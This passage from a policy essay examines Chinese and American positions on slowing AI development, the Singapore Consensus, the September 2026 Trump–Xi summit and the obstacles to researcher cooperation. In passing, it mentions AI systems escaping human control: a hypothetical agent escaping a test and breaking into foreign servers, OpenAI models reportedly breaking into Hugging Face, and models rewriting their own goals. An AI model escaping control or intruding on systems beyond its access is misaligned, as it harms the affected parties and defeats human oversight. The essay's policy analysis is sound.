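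Governments also have different priorities from most other groups. Tanner and colleagues report that consultations for the UN's 2026 dialogue on AI governance drew more than 1,500 written submissions. Only governments ranked capacity-building (helping countries develop and use AI) first. Most other groups put safety first.

### A research agenda and a Chinese safety association

In February 2025 the United States and Britain refused to sign a declaration at the Paris AI summit (Euronews, 2025). That April, Singapore's government brought together researchers from American companies and Chinese institutions, among others, to agree on what safety research the world needed. The resulting document, the Singapore Consensus, covers ways to assess risk, build trustworthy systems and control them after release.

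People who disagree about slowing down AI development could sign the text because it was about research and did not ask anyone to delay a model. A company in California and one in Hangzhou can both use a better test for deception, and neither loses much if its rival uses it too.

Singapore held a second meeting in May 2026. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) says the meeting's purpose was to increase investment in safety research so that the research keeps pace with AI's abilities. The document lists Tan Zhi Xuan, who had refused to review for NeurIPS that spring to protest its treatment of Chinese institutions.

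In February 2025, around the time of the Paris summit, China also created an organisation for foreign safety researchers to deal with, the China AI Safety and Development Association. It links existing bodies, including Tsinghua University, the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence and the Shanghai AI Laboratory, and represents China in international discussions much as Britain's AI Security Institute represents Britain. Unlike the British institute, which is a single government laboratory with its own testers, the association is a network.

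The association's members include people who have warned about extreme risks, and they could hardly speak for China abroad without official approval. This makes the association a useful channel to the government. But it is poorly suited to organizing a refusal, because it has no power over Chinese companies and depends on the state's goodwill.

### Beijing's reply and the September summit

Amodei's essay of 12 September 2026 was a test of whether a Western appeal for restraint could find support in China. Besides proposing a slowdown and limits on chip sales, he asked Washington not to sell China chipmaking equipment and to act against smuggling and Chinese use of data centres abroad, according to *Beijing calls Amodei’s AI slowdown plan a Cold War script* (Stan, 2026). China's commerce ministry dismissed the plan as Cold War thinking (Stan, 2026). The foreign ministry said in one sentence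 that China would continue the "open, inclusive development of AI for the benefit of all", according to the Russian technology site iXBT (2026).

Chinese state media made a more detailed case. Qi (2026), in *US AI ‘slow down vs no moratorium’ is not real conflict*, quoted experts who thought both sides of the American debate wanted to contain China. Global Times' *How US AI executives' calls for a safety slowdown* (2026) accused the companies asking for a slowdown of protecting their dominance, and pointed out that they were still expanding their computing power, releasing models and preparing to go public.

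The objection that a slowdown would lock in the American lead is partly right, even without chip controls. Suppose Chinese companies are six months behind American ones. If both sides halve their speed, Chinese companies will need twelve months to reach today's American level. The difference in ability stays the same, but the American lead measured in time doubles. Chip controls would widen the gap further.

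This objection applies to a speed limit, but not to every form of restraint. If both countries agreed to cap the ability of their AI systems, the side that was behind could still catch up to the cap. A ban on one dangerous practice, such as letting AI train its successor without human review, would also leave China free to close the gap by other means. Western researchers who want Chinese support would probably do better to propose limits like these and keep them separate from arguments about chips.

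When Trump and Xi met in Washington on 24 September, their governments agreed on the "Super Intelligence Dialogue" and a mechanism for notifying each other of AI incidents. If an AI agent escaped from an American company's test and broke into Chinese servers, for example, a quick explanation might persuade Beijing that it was an accident and not an attack.

The mechanism resembles the emergency agreements that the Venice signers requested two years earlier, but it also resembles an ordinary crisis hotline, which diplomats could have proposed without scientists. *Chinese Leaders Reject Calls From Anthropic & OpenAI To Slow Down* (Kanchwala, 2026) reports that the status of the dialogue and the mechanism was unclear by early December. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Vice-Premier He Lifeng, who were expected to follow up, did not appear to have met on the issue at the November summit in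 Shenzhen.

A more limited idea, restricting military uses of AI, also reached the leaders. In Hong Kong in November 2025, Chinese and American experts agreed that such restrictions could make cooperation easier (Chen and Chen, *Chinese and US experts agree that AI use in defence sector*). A year later Bessent said that Trump and Xi wanted humans involved in military decisions. The experts may have contributed to this, but Xi and President Joe Biden had already agreed in 2024 that humans should control decisions to use nuclear weapons.

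### What Chinese experts think of a slowdown

Chinese experts, like American ones, disagree about AI risk. Yao has called AI a greater threat to humanity than nuclear or biological weapons, and in October 2025 he signed an international call to prohibit superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it can be built safely. Zeng Yi of the Chinese Academy of Sciences, who ran the Chinese survey on human-level AI, told the UN Security Council in 2023 that AI carried a risk of human extinction.

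In 2023 several AI experts in mainland China and Hong Kong backed an open letter from the West that asked for a halt to training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model. One warned that progress was "too fast", according to the South China Morning Post's *Several Chinese AI experts back call by Musk and others*. Supporting a pause was easier then, because no Chinese company had a model as good as GPT-4 and a pause would have held back mainly Americans.

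Such warnings still appear in official media. China Daily, a state newspaper, published an interview headlined "Better slow than sorry", which was reprinted in Macau Post Daily's *Superintelligence development*. One question was what would happen if superintelligence turned out to be "super-malevolent". A disclaimer said the views were not necessarily the newspaper's, but a Chinese researcher who worries about superintelligence can evidently say so in print.

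Senior advisers rejected a general slowdown in AI development at a forum in Hong Kong on 2 December 2026. Tsinghua University, the Hong Kong University of Science and Technology and the National University of Singapore hosted the forum. The South China Morning Post reported the debate the next day, and Kanchwala summarizes it. Two days before the forum, Amodei and Altman had published essays saying their companies had slowed internal development.

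Gao Wen directs Peng Cheng Laboratory in Shenzhen and sits on China's national strategic advisory committee on AI. He said "development is paramount" and opposed curbing progress over any single concern, but he accepted restrictions on systems that could exceed their design limits or rewrite their own goals.

Gong Ke, who heads a Chinese institute for AI strategy, said that evidence and market forces should set the pace, not powerful people with vested interests. He compared AI to civil aviation, where strict safety rules coexist with innovation, and asked for mandatory incident reporting. His comparison supports stronger limits than he seems to want. An airliner cannot carry passengers until a regulator has certified it, and regulators can ground every aircraft of a type after a crash. China's aviation authority was the first to ground the Boeing 737 MAX, in March 2019.

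Xue Lan of Tsinghua University, who moderated the discussion, was more cautious. He warned that companies might not know in advance when a model would cross the limits they had set. If he is right, Gao's restriction would be hard to apply, because nobody could say beforehand which systems it covered.

The state news agency's account, *专家学者汇聚香港共商AI全球治理* (Xie, 2026), covered the speeches on trustworthy AI, education and international cooperation but not the argument over slowing down.

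Chinese company leaders have a different reason for continuing to develop AI. Xu Zhijun, Huawei's rotating chairman, said that people in China probably felt AI's risks much less than Americans did. He argued that Chinese companies should catch up first, and that they would then judge the risks as the leading American companies do (fuller remarks in ifeng, *美国巨头们呼吁放缓AI开发*, 2026). Chip controls slow China's progress, so if Xu is right, they may also delay the moment when its companies begin to worry.

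In a November essay in *Qiushi*, the Communist Party's theory journal, Qing Yuan (2026) gave a stronger warning than Xu, writing that frontier models already show signs of escaping human constraints. But Qing Yuan blamed "certain countries" for imposing export controls and said that the resulting loss of trust had delayed work on military AI and joint risk assessment. The essay recommended building trust by first cooperating on less sensitive subjects, such as climate warnings, public health and disaster relief.

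That sequence would leave the hardest limits until last, perhaps too late if AI is improving as fast as the essay suggests. Still, the journal published the warning deliberately, and repeated it on its website eleven days later in a shorter version of the essay (2026).

In *谁来背人工智能可能失控这口“锅”？*, an earlier comment on the same website, Zhong Yan (2026) was blunter about slowing down. Writing after OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face in July, he called loss of control a real risk and blamed America's market-led approach for giving too little attention to safety. He wrote that the right response was to govern AI faster, and certainly not to refuse to develop it.

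Gao, Amodei and the Beijing signers all single out systems that could change themselves beyond human control. In his latest essay, Amodei proposed a speed limit on recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build their own successors. Gao would restrict systems that rewrite their own goals, and the Beijing signers wanted no self-improvement without human approval. These rules differ, since a model could improve its own code without changing its goals, but they are close enough that a joint group of researchers could try to write one definition that both governments could test.

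### What stops them from acting together

The Chinese state allows researchers to organise only within limits it sets. Professional associations need official approval and generally contain Communist Party branches, and every legal trade union belongs to a single party-led federation. The China Computer Federation could organise a boycott of NeurIPS because it was defending Chinese researchers against an American rule. Joining a boycott of a Chinese company would be much more dangerous.

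In March 2019 Chinese programmers used GitHub, an American code-sharing website, to protest against "996", the practice of working from nine to nine, six days a week. They listed companies that demanded such hours, and more than 200,000 users marked the page as a favourite. Several Chinese browsers blocked it. Employees of Microsoft, which owns GitHub, then signed a letter asking the company to keep the page available to everyone, and it stayed online.

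This is perhaps the best example of solidarity between technology workers in the two countries, although it had nothing to do with AI safety. The Americans controlled something the Chinese programmers needed and could protect it without asking the programmers to take further risks. China's highest court declared 996 schedules illegal in 2021, but the authorities had their own reasons for acting against large technology companies that year, and many firms kept the long hours.

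Researchers' freedom to travel is hard to protect. The Wall Street Journal reported in early 2025 that Chinese authorities had told leading AI entrepreneurs and researchers to avoid visiting the United States, partly because they feared the travelers would reveal secrets. Some DeepSeek employees reportedly had to hand in their passports. Engineers who know how a company's next model works probably won't get permission to attend a safety meeting abroad, though a professor may.

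Researchers in the two countries do not always read the same arguments. AI Frontiers' *Chinese Audiences Are Reading Western AI Safety Discourse* found that Western essays on AI risk circulate in China with passages changed or removed. One translation replaced "CCP" (Chinese Communist Party) with "large state entities". Another left out a paragraph in which Amodei named the party as a threat. Publishers probably made these changes more out of caution than on direct orders. The changes let Chinese readers discuss the technical risks but hide how often American writers on AI safety treat the Chinese government as one of the dangers.

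The United States restricts contact in other ways. Sanctions and export rules make lawyers wary of collaborations with Chinese laboratories, and foreign employees depend on visas. In 2026 the government barred foreign nationals from certain AI models. A Chinese citizen in an American laboratory might therefore be unable to examine a model that colleagues consider dangerous, let alone discuss it with a former classmate in Beijing.

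These rules help explain where people meet. None of the five International Dialogues took place in the United States, and Singapore hosted both meetings on research priorities.

Nobody has identified an employee of a Chinese company among the signers of the July 2026 staff statement on pacing AI, though two of its most senior signers, Shengjia Zhao and Dawn Song of Meta, earned their undergraduate degrees at Tsinghua University in China. The statement was addressed to the US government, so a DeepSeek engineer who signed it would have been asking a rival state to help slow their own country's industry. A parallel statement addressed to the Chinese government would have removed that obstacle, but an engineer might still have been afraid to sign it.

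### Is Western restraint bound to be one-sided?

Western researchers can publish letters, resign and embarrass their employers, while their Chinese counterparts mostly cannot. Opponents of restraint by Western researchers therefore argue that successful protest would slow American companies but not Chinese ones. In *Two missing pieces in the AI safety discussion* (2026), the economist Noah Smith supports taking the danger from AI seriously but argues that China must become "properly scared" as well.

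Some people in China doubt that joint statements show much fear of AI. *My assessment of the Chinese AI safety community*, a forum post by a pseudonymous writer, argues that Chinese scientists have learned which words Western colleagues like to hear, and that "China wants to win". The writer also imagines how American appeals for treaties must sound in Beijing while Washington is trying to cripple Chinese AI. The post is one person's impression and predates Xi's recent warnings, but it is a good reason not to treat a signature on a joint statement as a promise.

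Recent events give the argument some support. According to Faisal (2026), in *China's AI Experts Reject US Calls to Slow Frontier Research*, Amodei wrote in his November essay that Anthropic had delayed training its next frontier model by at least six weeks to improve security and clean up its data. Altman said OpenAI's slowdown had come "at a real competitive cost". No Chinese company has announced a similar slowdown, and the advisers in Hong Kong declined to recommend one. If an American company were three months ahead and its Chinese rival did not slow down, a six-week delay would use up about half its lead.

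The usual explanation for Chinese scientists' public silence is that they persuade their government privately. Yao, Xue and Zeng have access to officials that most Western critics of the race lack, and the Chinese government reviews models before release, so it could impose a limit quickly if its leaders wanted one. If the scientists do work this way, their public silence is weak evidence of what they tell officials.

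This reply is plausible but hard to test, because private advice leaves few traces. It also assumes that the people inside want restraint, but Gao has access too, and he wants development to continue. A Chinese leader who hears both Yao and Gao can choose between them, just as Trump could choose between Amodei and Nvidia's Jensen Huang. The strongest evidence for persuasion from inside is that Xi and *Qiushi* now discuss loss of control. This shows that the subject is acceptable, but not that anyone has slowed down.

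Freedom to protest has not produced much restraint by the American state either. In 2026, Western researchers had open letters, famous resignations and the support of several chief executives, but Trump still refused to slow down. So far, their greater freedom to protest has mattered more for companies than for governments. A few American companies have delayed their own work, which has set them back, but only by a little compared with their advantage in chips.

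The asymmetry matters less when researchers refuse to support one military use than when they ask for a general slowdown, because a slowdown requires others to join. Western researchers who want a slowdown have good reason to make it conditional on steps they can observe in China.

China's planned AI law could provide such a step. The government confirmed in May that it was speeding up work on a comprehensive law, and Gao has said publicly which systems he would restrict. A clause requiring companies to get approval before a model trains its successor would bind Zhipu, which wants to automate that work. It would also give American researchers much stronger evidence than a joint statement to show officials who say China will never hold back.
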